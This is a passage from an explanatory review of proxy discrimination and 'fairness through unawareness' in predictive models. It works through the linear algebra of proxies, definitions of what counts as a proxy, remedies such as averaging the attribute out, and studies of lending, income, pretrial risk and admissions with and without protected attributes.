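with β = 1 and γ = −2. Each earlier loan then adds $100 to the expected profit, and belonging to group 1 takes away $200. Suppose also that equal numbers of applicants have repaid no loans, one loan and two loans, and that group 1 makes up 20%, 50% and 80% of them. Each earlier loan raises the chance that an applicant belongs to group 1 by 30 percentage points, so

a = 0.2 + δx + remainder,

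where δ = 0.3 and the remainder has no correlation with x. Substituting this into the first equation gives

y = 0.2γ + (β + γδ)x + (γ × remainder + error).

Nothing in the last bracket correlates with x, so if a program has enough data but no access to a, it will give x a weight of β + γδ, which is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

The blind model adds $40 for each earlier loan repaid instead of $100. It deducts $60 because people who have repaid more loans are more likely to belong to group 1, which lowers the profit by $200, and it makes the same deduction for applicants in group 0. If belonging to group 1 lowered the profit by $400, the model would subtract $20 for each loan repaid (a weight of −0.2).

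The distortion disappears if x does not help predict the group (δ = 0) or if the group does not help predict profit once the lender knows x (γ = 0). *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) gives an example of the second case, in which the blind price equals the price based on full information.

With many features, the same substitution changes every weight. If â is the best linear guess at a from all the features together, the blind prediction is

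β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + γâ.

The blind model approaches the aware one as â approaches a. Features that each reveal little about a can together predict it well. Suppose that two groups are the same size, and that each of 100 independent traits occurs in 60% of one group and 40% of the other. Any one trait identifies a person's group correctly 60% of the time, but a count of all 100 does so about 98% of the time.

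Some features reveal the attribute only in combination. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) found that no woman in a set of German credit records was both single and borrowing to buy a car. In those records, being single and borrowing for a car therefore identified an applicant as a man.

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that machine learning will almost inevitably find proxies when a protected attribute predicts the outcome and no permitted feature captures the reason more directly. For example, if an employer wants to avoid applicants with criminal records but can't see the records, race may help predict who has one. Supplying the records would bring γ closer to zero. But extra data can also make the group easier to guess, and collecting it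 reduces applicants' privacy.

### What counts as a proxy

In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) compares the broad definition of a proxy (any feature that carries information about the attribute) with several narrower ones and finds a counterexample to most of them.

Correlation is the simplest test of whether a feature is a proxy for a protected attribute, but its result depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that correlates with race in the United States as a whole, doesn't in Georgia, and correlates strongly in Atlanta. Correlation also counts too many features as proxies. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant correlates with race, yet it would be odd to call it a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia.

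In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues count a feature as a proxy for a protected attribute only if each predicts the other. By this standard, the changing room a person uses at a gym is a proxy for their sex. The number of their locker inside it is not, because although it predicts their sex, their sex doesn't predict which locker they use. Datta and colleagues would treat the locker number as an input from which a model can build a proxy, since the model can work out the changing room from it.

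Another definition of a proxy requires the attribute to cause the feature, directly or indirectly, as sex does with maternity leave. This excludes features that only share a cause with the attribute. For instance, an employer that wants to avoid high healthcare costs might favour people willing to gather shopping carts, an example that Tschantz takes from Walmart. Good health makes people both cheaper to insure and more willing to do this work, but the lower cost and the willingness don't cause each other.

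Prince and Schwarcz call a feature a proxy if at least part of its usefulness comes from its link with the protected attribute. The US Federal Reserve's definition is stricter and requires all of the feature's predictive power to come from that link. Under the last definition, a feature is a proxy if somebody chose it in order to reach the protected group.

These tests can give different results for the same feature. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model assigns higher premiums to members of a Facebook group that campaigns to improve African Americans' access to testing for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers.

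| Test | Is membership a proxy for race? | Is it a proxy for genetic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Membership correlates with the attribute | Yes | Yes |
| Each predicts the other well | No, most black people are not members | No, most carriers are not members |
| The attribute helps to cause membership | Probably | Probably, through illness in the family |
| Membership predicts claims because of the attribute | No | Yes |
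| The insurer chose it to reach the group | No, if it only asked for accurate predictions | No, for the same reason |

The fourth row gives Prince and Schwarcz's own judgment. Membership would probably stop predicting claims if the insurer added genetic data to the model. But it would predict claims as well as before if the insurer added race, provided that income, access to healthcare and similar features explain any racial difference in life expectancy.

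An auditor can run this check by fitting a model with and without the attribute and comparing the weights. The FTC took this approach in a 2007 report on the credit scores that car insurers use. Tschantz points out that the result can depend on the fitting method. If two features are identical, ridge regression, a common method, gives each half the weight, so each looks like a proxy for the other. An auditor should also look for weights that grow. The weight on earlier loans rises from 0.4 to 1 when the lender adds the attribute, and an auditor who looked only for shrinking weights would miss this change.

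Tschantz concludes that no single definition of a proxy is correct. Almost every feature is at least a weak proxy for something, so a rule against all proxies would forbid nearly all prediction, and a precise rule would miss cases that people reasonably object to.

### Deleting proxies

The usual remedy is to remove features suspected of being proxies. Lenders keep "green and yellow and red lists for variables", according to interviews quoted in Nirek Sharma's *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026). Removing a feature guarantees only that the model can't use that feature. Prince and Schwarcz argue that removing the obvious proxies leads the program to use less obvious ones. In the linear model, the weights on the remaining features shift to capture whatever those features still reveal about the group.

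Deleting a feature also discards β, its own predictive value. A lender that deletes the number of earlier loans can't distinguish someone who has repaid two loans from someone who has repaid none.

Prince and Schwarcz suggest keeping a feature only if the firm can give a plausible causal explanation for it. Stained teeth in a photograph may predict early death because they suggest smoking, but no such explanation connects hairstyle with mortality. Prince and Schwarcz add that a feature with a causal link to the outcome cannot be acting as a proxy. The lender's model is a counterexample, because each repaid loan actually adds $100 and the blind model still deducts $60 for what the loan reveals about the group.

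### Averaging the attribute out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to keep a feature's own predictive value and remove the rest. The lender first fits the model with the attribute, which gives β = 1 and γ = −2. It then gives every applicant the population average of a, here 0.5, so the prediction becomes

βx + 0.5γ = x − 1.

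The result is a blind model in which each earlier loan counts for its full $100.

| Loans repaid before | Average profit, group 0 | Average profit, group 1 | Blind model | Attribute averaged out | Earlier loans deleted too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | −$200 | −$40 | −$100 | $0 |
| One | $100 | −$100 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Two | $200 | $0 | $40 | $100 | $0 |

Averaging the attribute out reduces accuracy, because the blind model's squared error is lowest at a weight of 0.4. Any other weight w adds (w − 0.4)² times the variance of x, which is two-thirds. Averaging therefore adds 0.24 to the squared error, while deleting the feature, which sets w to zero, adds only 0.11. The comparison reverses if group 1 is more profitable instead of less, with γ = 2. The best blind weight is then 1.6, and deletion adds 1.71 while averaging still adds 0.24. More generally, averaging is more accurate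 than deletion whenever the feature's own effect and its proxy effect have the same sign.

Pope and Sydnor tested the method on data from a US programme that predicts which unemployed people need help finding work. They report that it removed proxy effects without losing accuracy relative to a ban on the contested features.

The method doesn't equalise results. Group 1 has repaid more loans on average, so its average prediction is $32 higher than group 0's in the blind model and $80 higher once the lender averages the attribute out. The method also doesn't correct every kind of biased data. Averaging would remove a penalty that supervisors applied equally to everybody in one group, because γ would absorb it. But if they marked down only some members, such as those with career breaks, the weight on career breaks could absorb the penalty, and averaging would then leave it in place.

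Prince and Schwarcz add practical objections. Firms must collect the attribute and learn how well it predicts, which might tempt some to discriminate on purpose. Regulators may lack the expertise to check the calculation. A law requiring the method could also face a constitutional challenge, because it would make firms consider race when building their models.

Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, give a version for yes-or-no decisions. They train a model with the attribute, make predictions as if everyone belonged to the same group, and choose the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. Their test for hidden discrimination compares people within a group. If the aware model ranks one woman above another, the blind model should not reverse their order. The lender's model with a weight of −0.2 fails this test for every pair of applicants with different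 numbers of earlier loans.

They prove that their method gives the most accurate blind model that passes the test, as long as the aware model ranks people by the same formula in both groups. This condition fails if a feature means something different for each group, as family history did in the cancer study by Zink and colleagues. A blind model may then be unable to match the aware model's ranking in both groups.

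Ghili and colleagues used census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Their method lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 82.4%. Always predicting the more common answer would have been right 75.6% of the time, so the method lost about 3% of the model's gain over that baseline.

### The insurance version

Insurers have a formula that does the same for any model, linear or not. Write μ(x, a) for the expected claims of a customer with features x in group a. The blind price is

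Σ μ(x, a)P(a | x),

where P(a | x) is the share of customers with features x who belong to group a. As *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) points out, the blind price therefore contains an implicit guess at the customer's group. Lindholm and colleagues proposed replacing that guess with the same group shares for everyone:

h(x) = Σ μ(x, a)P(a).

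They call the result the discrimination-free price. For example, suppose an insurer has 500 female and 500 male customers, and 400 of the women drive small cars while 400 of the men drive large ones.

| | Expected claims, women | Expected claims, men | Blind price | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small car | €300 | €500 | €340 | €400 |
| Large car | €500 | €900 | €820 | €700 |

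The blind model charges €480 more for a large car, although a large car adds only €200 to a woman's expected claims and €400 to a man's. The rest of the difference arises because most drivers of large cars are men. The new formula charges €300 more, the average of the two true differences. Removing the proxy for sex therefore raises the price for most of the women (the 400 with small cars) and lowers it for the 400 men with large cars.

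The new prices also bring in too little money. They average €550 per customer, while claims average €580. The insurer can correct this by changing the group weights to 60% for men and 40% for women. The prices then become €420 and €740, which cover the claims exactly.

According to *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025), the two formulas agree if the attribute adds nothing to the prediction once the insurer knows x. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) offers an alternative based on how sensitive a price is to the attribute. In its simulated example, the new price rises faster for risky customers, and for the riskiest, it exceeds even the best estimate for men.

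### Reducing what a feature reveals

Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, proposes altering a proxy instead of deleting it. For instance, a lender might cap the recorded length of credit history so that it no longer reveals which applicants are old but still separates new borrowers from experienced ones.

The first step is to find features that need altering. Sharma divides each feature into ranges and finds the one with the highest share of group members. The feature counts as a proxy if that share reaches

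T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of everyone in the data. B is the strength of evidence the lender requires, measured by how many times more common the range is among members than among other people. A fixed cut-off would be unfair to small groups. A share of 95% needs evidence of strength 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but 614 for one that makes up 3%.

Sharma's test searches for the range of a feature's values that reveals the most about the protected attribute, because an average can hide that range. In one set of census records, a standard measure of average association ranked "United States" above "China", "India" and "Vietnam" as an indicator of whether someone was Asian or a Pacific Islander.

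In the second step, a program learns a correction g from the applicant's other features and adds it to the proxy. Training minimises

(highest group share)² + λ × (average squared correction),

so a smaller λ allows larger corrections. The program needs the protected attribute during training, but not when it corrects the record of a new applicant.

Sharma tested this on 2018 Californian census data, using a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The test flagged education as a proxy for belonging to "some other race", a census category that covered 11.7% of people overall but about 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Deleting education lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One corrected version of the feature lowered the group's highest share at any education level to 16% and kept 77% of the accuracy that deletion lost. A stronger correction lowered the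 share to 14% and kept 51%. Adding enough random noise to lower the share to 15% kept none of that accuracy.

This was an easy case, because education was a weak proxy that the test caught only at a low setting of B = 3. The guarantee also covers only one feature at a time, and Sharma acknowledges that several features that each pass the test can still reveal the group together. The model also receives all the features from which the program calculated g, so a flexible enough model could work out g, subtract it and recover the original feature. It is unclear whether courts would accept the method. Upstart paid for the research and has applied for patents on the method.

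Datta and colleagues search a trained model for any part of the calculation that both acts as a proxy and influences the result, then remove it. This can catch a proxy formed from several features that look harmless individually. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) adapts this definition of proxy use to linear models.

### Equal selection rates without the attribute

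Disparate learning processes rely on proxies to equalise selection rates between groups. They use the protected attribute in training but not in prediction, so they can succeed only if the permitted features carry information about group membership.

Lipton and colleagues prove that, for any pair of group selection rates, a blind model is never more accurate than one that openly uses the attribute to set a separate threshold for each group, and is equally accurate only if both make the same decisions. Suppose that a blind lender approves a woman with a 55% chance of repaying and refuses another with a 65% chance. Swapping the two decisions leaves the approval rate for women unchanged and makes the lender right more often. The lender can repeat such swaps until everyone it approves in each group is more likely to repay than everyone it refuses in that group, which gives each group its own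 threshold. The proof assumes that the lender knows the true probabilities.

They illustrate the theorem with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past hiring had depended only on experience, which averaged 5 years for women and 11 for men. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had not affected hiring. An ordinary model was 96% accurate but selected women at 26% of the rate for men. The researchers then used a method by Zafar and colleagues to train a blind model to equalise the rates. It selected women at 105% of the men's rate by favouring long hair, and its accuracy fell to 74%. It rejected several women with at least 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and selected some less experienced men because theirs was long.

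Only part of the 22-point fall in accuracy came from withholding sex from the model. The simulation's formulas imply that using separate thresholds for men and women to equalize hiring rates would be about 80% accurate. Equalizing the rates in a population with unequal experience therefore accounts for roughly 16 of the lost points, and doing so without using sex accounts for about 6. The blind model's use of hair length to decide cases is a stronger objection to it than the lost accuracy.

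Lipton and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had nearly equal admission rates, so they created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance (an AUC of 0.59). Training a gender-blind model for equal rates changed 43 decisions in the test data from admit to reject, including 5 for women whose records resembled men's. This method could raise women's admission rate only from 71.4% to 77.6% of men's. Separate thresholds for men and women raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to close to 100% when accuracy fell by less than one further percentage point.

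Group thresholds came closer to equal rates than the blind method on four of five public datasets and did about equally well on the fifth. Some of the gap may be due to the approximations used in this particular blind method. On credit-card data, the blind method made both accuracy and equality of rates worse.

Later proofs show that even an ideal method would have to guess the attribute. Gaucher and colleagues established this in 2023 for yes-or-no decisions. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, extended it to numerical predictions, such as a salary. They consider two groups and require the predictions to have the same distribution in both. The most accurate blind prediction then depends on the best ordinary guess at the outcome and on

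Δ(x) = P(group 1 | x)/P(group 1) − P(group 2 | x)/P(group 2),

which measures how strongly someone's features point to one group. Two candidates with the same expected salary can receive different predictions because one of them looks more like a member of group 1. The formula can also reverse the order of two people in the same group, as the hiring model did.

This is because changing some predictions closes more of the gap than changing others. Changing the prediction for someone whose features hardly reveal their group affects both groups almost equally, so it does little to close the gap. The ideal method therefore makes larger changes for people whose features reveal more about their group. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) show that the optimal prediction still depends on Δ when the rule only penalises a gap between the groups. They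 also warn that guessing each person's group and then applying a formula designed for known groups generally fails to equalise the predictions.

### Whether a rebuilt attribute breaks the rule

One side of the dispute holds that a model which reconstructs the attribute breaks the rule in substance. In support of this view, Sonna and Grastien prove that if real people's features include a proxy for the attribute, two models can make the same decision about every real person even though only one formally uses the attribute. In their credit data, a rule that approves single men who borrow for cars would have the same effects as one that approves single people who borrow for cars, so banning only the first would protect nobody. Lipton and colleagues likewise argue that a blind model which computes the attribute from other features should be "no less legally suspect" than one that receives it.

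Others reply that a feature with its own predictive value is legitimate even if it correlates with a protected attribute. Credit scores differ between racial groups, but lenders' compliance staff generally accept them because they measure how people have handled debt. The legal scholars Alexander and Cole, as summarised by Tschantz, hesitate to condemn even features that work only as proxies. In their view, the law forbids accurate discrimination partly because open use of race or sex reinforces contempt for a group, and a proxy that nobody has noticed does not do this. This argument gives firms a reason not to examine their models. Grimmelmann and Westreich would require employers to explain why a model that disadvantages a group is doing more than detecting membership of it.

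Those who defend credit scores are often defending β, while those who complain about reconstruction are objecting to γδ, a different part of the same weight. For the lender, β is $100 per earlier loan and γδ is −$60, so it could keep the first and remove the second. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* proposes a looser compromise, in which lawmakers would cap each feature's proxy power and adjust the caps as courts learn more.

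Even after the two parts are separated, people can disagree about whether the lender should use β. Income predicts repayment in its own right, but past discrimination may have lowered one group's income, and averaging out the attribute leaves that effect in place. This is acceptable under the anticlassification view, because the lender treats everyone with the same income alike, but it may be the main injustice under the antisubordination view. To calculate either part, the lender must also record its applicants' group and fit an aware model first, which only the weakest version of the blind rule allows.

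## Studies that fit the same model with and without the attribute

A researcher whose data include the protected attribute can measure how removing it affects a model. The researcher fits the model to past records, then deletes the attribute and fits the model again with the same program, settings and outcome. Both versions are then used to make predictions for people left out of the training data. Any difference in their accuracy, or in their results for men and women, should come from deleting the attribute.

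Some of the difference between the two fits may come from chance. Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, studied a model that ranks applicants to a selective American university. At most 9% of applicants consistently reached the top 20%, whereas in a perfectly stable ranking 20% would. Changing only which past applications are in the training sample can move an applicant in or out of the top group. Researchers therefore often repeat the comparison on several random splits of the data.

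The comparison can't show how people would have behaved if a lender or judge had not refused them. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) analysed bail decisions in New York City and had to drop 114,669 of 379,048 cases because the defendant stayed in jail and so had no chance to miss a court date. The comparison also can't show what happens once people act on the predictions. A judge may overrule a score, and a job seeker may stay unemployed because a model excluded them from job training.

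### Income, employment and job training

In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) found that models without protected attributes were almost as accurate as models with them. They used three sets of records. Two came from the US census and covered between 1.4 and 3.2 million people, depending on the comparison. With these, the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, or whether the person had a job. The third covered 69,372 job seekers in German-speaking Switzerland, and the models predicted whether they would work for at least six of the next 24 months. The protected attributes were sex and race in the American data (with only black and white people in the race comparison), and sex and citizenship in the Swiss data.

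Höltgen and Oliver fitted a logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees to each dataset. Boosted trees are hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones. Unlike a simple logistic regression, they can give education or age a different weight for men and women.

With a threshold of 50%, dropping the attribute never lowered accuracy by as much as 1%, and sometimes raised it. The selection-rate gap fell by between 15% and 80%. It fell most when sex was removed from logistic regression on the income data and from trees on the employment data. Removing race cut the gap by about 20% in the American data, with almost no loss of accuracy. The type of model affected accuracy more than the attribute did, since trees were about 5 percentage points more accurate than logistic regression in both American datasets.

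Part of the explanation is the way logistic regression uses a group attribute. It predicts a probability p from the equation

ln(p / (1 − p)) = c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + kg,

where g is 1 for women and 0 for men. The term k shifts every woman by the same amount on this logarithmic scale, but the effect on her probability depends on where she starts. A shift of 0.75 separates a prediction of 90% from one of 95%. It also separates 50% from 68%. A value of k that fits the average difference between men and women can therefore push many women just below a threshold of 50%.

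In the income data, k was −0.86. Women whom the model gave a probability between 30% and 50% made up 6.9% of everyone in the data, and without k they would have received between 50% and 70%. Deleting k and changing nothing else would therefore make the model classify all these women as high earners, which would shrink the gap by 14.5 percentage points, or 64%. Höltgen and Oliver calculate that accuracy would change by at most 0.7 points in either direction. The formula for lost accuracy then implies that between 45% and 55% of these women earned more than $50,000, so either classification would be wrong for about half of them.

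They also fitted models to census records from New York using only education and sex.

| Model | Education men need | Education women need | Men selected | Women selected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware logistic regression | Associate's degree (two years) | Master's degree | 47.7% | 21.2% | 70.0% |
| Blind logistic regression | Bachelor's degree | Bachelor's degree | 38.9% | 44.9% | 69.9% |
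| Aware trees | Bachelor's degree | Master's degree | 38.9% | 21.2% | 70.3% |

The aware logistic regression's selection rate was 26.5 points higher for men than for women. The aware trees had a gap of 17.7 points and were slightly more accurate, so about a third of the first model's gap came from applying the same group term to everybody. The rest reflected a real difference in earnings between men and women with the same education. The blind model removed both parts of the gap. It selected more women than men because more of the women had advanced degrees, and it slightly overestimated women's chances near the threshold.

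A threshold can also exaggerate a real difference even when every prediction is accurate. If every man had a 55% chance of a high income and every woman had a 45% chance, a threshold of 50% would select all the men and none of the women. In the national income data, men were 15 points more likely than women to earn over $50,000, but the aware logistic regression selected them about 23 points more often.

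Model multiplicity means that models with about the same accuracy can make different decisions. This happens most easily for people near the decision threshold. Reversing the decision about someone with a 52% chance of success lowers the probability of being right about that person by only 4 points. A lender willing to give up one point of overall accuracy could therefore reverse its decisions about a quarter of its applicants, if all of those applicants had chances of 48% or 52%. Höltgen and Oliver prove a general bound on how much two models can disagree for a given difference in accuracy. The bound depends on how many people have probabilities near 50%.

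Höltgen and Oliver apply these ideas to a system that Austria's public employment service designed to allocate job training. It sorts job seekers by their predicted chances of finding work and offers costly training to the middle group, but not to group C, the people with the lowest chances. A published version of the model deducts points for being a woman and further points for caring responsibilities, which it counts only for women. It put 5% of women and 3% of men in group C. Defenders of the system said it followed "the real chances on the labour market as far as possible". Legal and political disputes had kept the system out of use when Höltgen and Oliver wrote.

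The researchers did not have the Austrian records, so they built an approximation from the Swiss ones. They placed job seekers in group C if their predicted chance of enough work was below 25%.

| Model | Men in group C | Women in group C | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware logistic regression | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.680 |
| Blind logistic regression | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.680 |
| Aware trees | 3.9% | 8.3% | 0.700 |
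| Blind trees | 4.5% | 6.1% | 0.697 |

Removing sex from the trees cut the gap from 4.4 points to 1.6, a larger change than in the logistic regression. Trees have no fixed group term, so that term cannot be the whole explanation. The AUC is also little help in judging whether the change was right for the women concerned. It measures how well a model ranks everybody, and could stay almost the same even if most of the women who left group C really had a chance below 25%. These data also don't show who would gain most from training. The Austrian design is based on the assumption that people with middling chances would, but Höltgen and Oliver point out that observational records cannot establish this.

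Critics of the blind rule, such as Corbett-Davies and colleagues, would not consider a smaller gap an improvement in itself. If a woman's chance of finding work is 20%, predicting 28% makes the statistics more equal but does not by itself improve her chance. The higher prediction helps her only if training helps her find work. Höltgen and Oliver assume that a smaller gap is often desirable when it reduces accuracy only slightly, which is close to the American legal test for a less discriminatory alternative. They did not compare blindness with other ways of narrowing the gap, such as separate thresholds, and they warn against dropping protected attributes by default, particularly in medicine. They advise testing models with and without the attribute and requiring a good reason for using it.

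### Lending

In lending data, women have done better when the model is given their sex. Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, used an online lender's records to simulate the effects of different laws. The records covered more than 300,000 borrowers, according to *AI Bias*, a Smith School of Business summary from the university where two of the researchers worked or studied. The simulated lender could collect applicants' sex and use it, as in Singapore; collect it but not use it in individual decisions, as in the EU; or do neither, as in the United States. The Smith School's *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (2022) describes the same three regimes.

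Bans on using applicants' sex substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced the lender's profit. In one simulation, letting the model use sex lowered women's rejection rate by 30% to 50% and left men's unchanged. Women were more creditworthy than men who matched them on other features, but men tended to be stronger on features such as work experience. Most borrowers were men, so minimising total error fitted the model mainly to them.

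In logistic regression, the harm came from omitted-variable bias, as other features stood in for sex. In the machine learning models, Kelley and colleagues traced it to the step before fitting, when their procedure constructs new features from the raw data and selects the most useful ones. The procedure made different choices when sex was missing. A comparison that fixes the list of features in advance would miss this effect. The machine learning models still discriminated less than logistic regression and made more money.

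Kelley and colleagues also tested remedies for a lender that may collect data on applicants' sex but not use it to score them. Training on equal numbers of men and women, by either dropping some men or repeating some women, reduced discrimination. So did choosing the program's settings with women's results in mind. These remedies lowered accuracy and profit by varying amounts. Guessing each applicant's sex from other data and using the guess in the model reduced discrimination further and slightly raised profit. A court might well object that using a deliberate guess at sex is no different from using sex itself.

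A newer study supports the finding about women but gives the opposite result for black borrowers. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, examined 79,251 three-year personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019. They had all the features that the platform uses to estimate risk, but not its risk scores, so they fitted their own boosted trees, once with race and sex and once without. The platform had estimated both attributes from names and other information because it is not allowed to ask for them.

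The AUC was 0.665 for the blind model and 0.667 for the aware one, a difference well within the margin of error. But the blind model clearly underestimated default rates for black borrowers and slightly overestimated them for women. Its predictions were accurate on average for men and for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers. Coots and colleagues estimate that switching to the aware model would lower approval rates by 3 percentage points for black applicants and half a point for men, and raise them by 1.5 points for women. The average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points for black borrowers and hardly change for women.

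These errors also appear in the platform's profits. If it priced loans accurately and sought the same return at every level of risk, it should earn about the same on each group. It earned 7.7% a year on loans to black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. The platform actually seeks higher returns on riskier loans, which should have made loans to black borrowers and men more profitable. The differences remained when Coots and colleagues simulated every approved applicant accepting the first offer, so shopping around for better terms probably doesn't explain them.

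The study covers loans from one company, and errors in the estimates of race may hide part of the difference. Its evidence about the platform's own model is indirect but reasonable. Among people paying the same interest rate, black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men, as one would expect from the errors in the reconstructed model. Women therefore paid more than their risk warranted, while black borrowers paid less. Someone who holds the anticlassification view would accept both results as consequences of ignoring race and sex, while someone who holds the antisubordination view might object only to overcharging women.

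### Criminal justice

American federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a score that leaves out sex, to decide how closely to supervise people and what help to offer them. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* describes a test of the score by Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp (2016) on 14,310 offenders. They compared what the same score meant for each sex, rather than fitting a second model. Among people rated a "moderate" risk, 37% of women and 52% of men could expect a new arrest. At any given score, men were 2.27 times as likely as women to be arrested for a violent crime.

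Skeem and colleagues found that the score predicted rearrest strongly for both sexes, and that sex did not change the relation between the score and rearrest. A fixed group term, which caused problems in the income data, would therefore describe the difference between men and women fairly well here. They propose keeping the score and having officers interpret it differently for men and women.

Leaving out race did not have the same effect. In an earlier sample of more than 34,000 offenders, a given score meant roughly the same probability of rearrest for black and white people. Both samples used arrests to measure reoffending, though, so label bias could distort either result. If police are quicker to arrest men than women for the same conduct, the true difference in reoffending between men and women with a moderate score is smaller than 15 points.

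Risk assessments for young people have a similar problem. *Comparing meters to yards* used data on 241,596 young people from ten states to compare ways of building these assessments. Tools presented as neutral between the sexes often place girls in a higher category than their risk warrants, and methods that treat the sexes separately corrected this.

Yang and Dobbie object to blind models for a different reason. They analysed 264,379 cases of black and white men whom New York courts released before trial between November 2008 and November 2013. They predicted whether each man would miss a court date, using features such as age, current charge and past convictions. They based their model on the Public Safety Assessment, a prominent pretrial tool that excludes race.

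Among black defendants, 16% missed a court date, compared with 10% among white defendants. In a linear model that included race, the difference between otherwise similar black and white men was 3.5 percentage points. When Yang and Dobbie removed race, the weights on other features changed. For example, a charge of driving under the influence lowered the predicted risk by 6.4 points with race included and by 7.2 points without it. White defendants were three times as likely to face this charge, so in the model without race it also served as a proxy for being white.

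Whether the blind model harms black defendants depends on the alternative. The aware model's average prediction is 6 points higher for black defendants than for white ones. If a court kept that model's weights but gave everyone the same value for race, as in Pope and Sydnor's averaging method, the difference would fall to 2.5 points. The blind model's difference is between these two. Yang and Dobbie propose either averaging race out or learning the weights from white defendants alone. They report that each method would detain substantially fewer black defendants than commonly used blind tools. But a court would probably detain fewer black defendants with the blind model than with the aware one.

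The court has little reason to prefer any of these options for its accuracy. The weight of 3.5 points implies that averaging race out would raise the squared error by only about 0.2%, and that dropping race would raise it by less. Past convictions may reflect biased policing, and neither of Yang and Dobbie's methods corrects for that. Yang and Dobbie defended their methods as constitutional in 2020, before the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard.

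### College admissions

That ruling prompted Lee and colleagues to study four years of applications to an engineering-focused university. They simulated how the university's ranking of applicants would change if the model could no longer use race. Staff read applications in ranked order and can fill the class before they reach the end, so a good applicant with a low rank can miss out on a place.

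Without race, the top-ranked group became significantly less diverse, and its academic merit did not meaningfully improve. Most applicants' rankings also became more arbitrary, meaning they depended more on chance features of the training. These results count against the claim that considering race had greatly lowered academic quality at the university. They are weaker evidence about blindness in general, because models of this kind learn from past admissions decisions, which had taken race into account. Deleting race therefore removed the university's preference for diversity from the model, along with any information race carried about merit.

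Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this problem by predicting college grades instead of admissions decisions. Their blind model still admitted a substantially smaller share of black students at the same level of grades.

### Why the results differ

The table gives the changes that follow when a model loses the attribute.

| Domain and study | Attribute | Change in accuracy | Change in group results |
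|---|---|---|---|
| US income, Höltgen and Oliver | Sex | Less than 1% lower | Selection-rate gap falls by up to about 80% |
| US income and employment, Höltgen and Oliver | Race | Almost none | Selection-rate gap falls by about 20% |
| Swiss job seekers (trees), Höltgen and Oliver | Sex | AUC falls from 0.700 to 0.697 | Share excluded from training falls from 8.3% to 6.1% for women and rises from 3.9% to 4.5% for men |
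| Online lending, Kelley and colleagues | Sex | Profit falls slightly | Women's rejection rate rises by 43% to 100% in one simulation, men's stays the same |
| US personal loans, Coots and colleagues | Race and sex together | AUC falls from 0.667 to 0.665 | Approval rate rises 3 points for black applicants and falls 1.5 points for women |
| Federal supervision, Skeem and colleagues | Sex | No aware model for comparison | "Moderate" score means a 37% risk for women and 52% for men |
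| New York pretrial release, Yang and Dobbie | Race | Squared error rises by less than 0.2% | Racial gap in predicted risk falls below 6 points but stays above 2.5 |
| University ranking, Lee and colleagues | Race | No meaningful gain in academic merit | Top-ranked group becomes less diverse |
| Simulated admissions, Kleinberg and colleagues | Race | Comparison holds grades constant | Black share of the class falls substantially |

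Much of the disagreement arises because the attribute moves predictions in different directions. Among people with the same recorded features, women in the census data were less likely than men to have a high income, but women in the lending data were more likely to repay, and women under federal supervision were less likely to be arrested. Hiding sex therefore raises women's predicted incomes as well as their predicted risk of default and arrest. The effect of hiding race also varied. It lowered the predicted risk of black borrowers, but it hid the strengths of some black college applicants, whose high-school records meant something different from those of white applicants.

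How many decisions change when a model loses the attribute depends partly on how many people have predictions near the threshold. In the Swiss data, the logistic regression that used sex gave only about 2% of job seekers a chance below 25%, so removing sex could not change the gap between women and men by much. The trees that used sex made more extreme predictions and put 8.3% of women below 25%, so removing it could change the gap more. A lender that sets interest rates has no single threshold, so even a small error in someone's predicted risk can change what that person pays.

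In theory, dropping an attribute doesn't reduce accuracy if the permitted features already account for the difference between the groups. That was roughly true of race in the federal risk score but not of sex. Even a long list of features may not be enough, since Coots and colleagues had every variable the platform used and still found errors for women and black borrowers.

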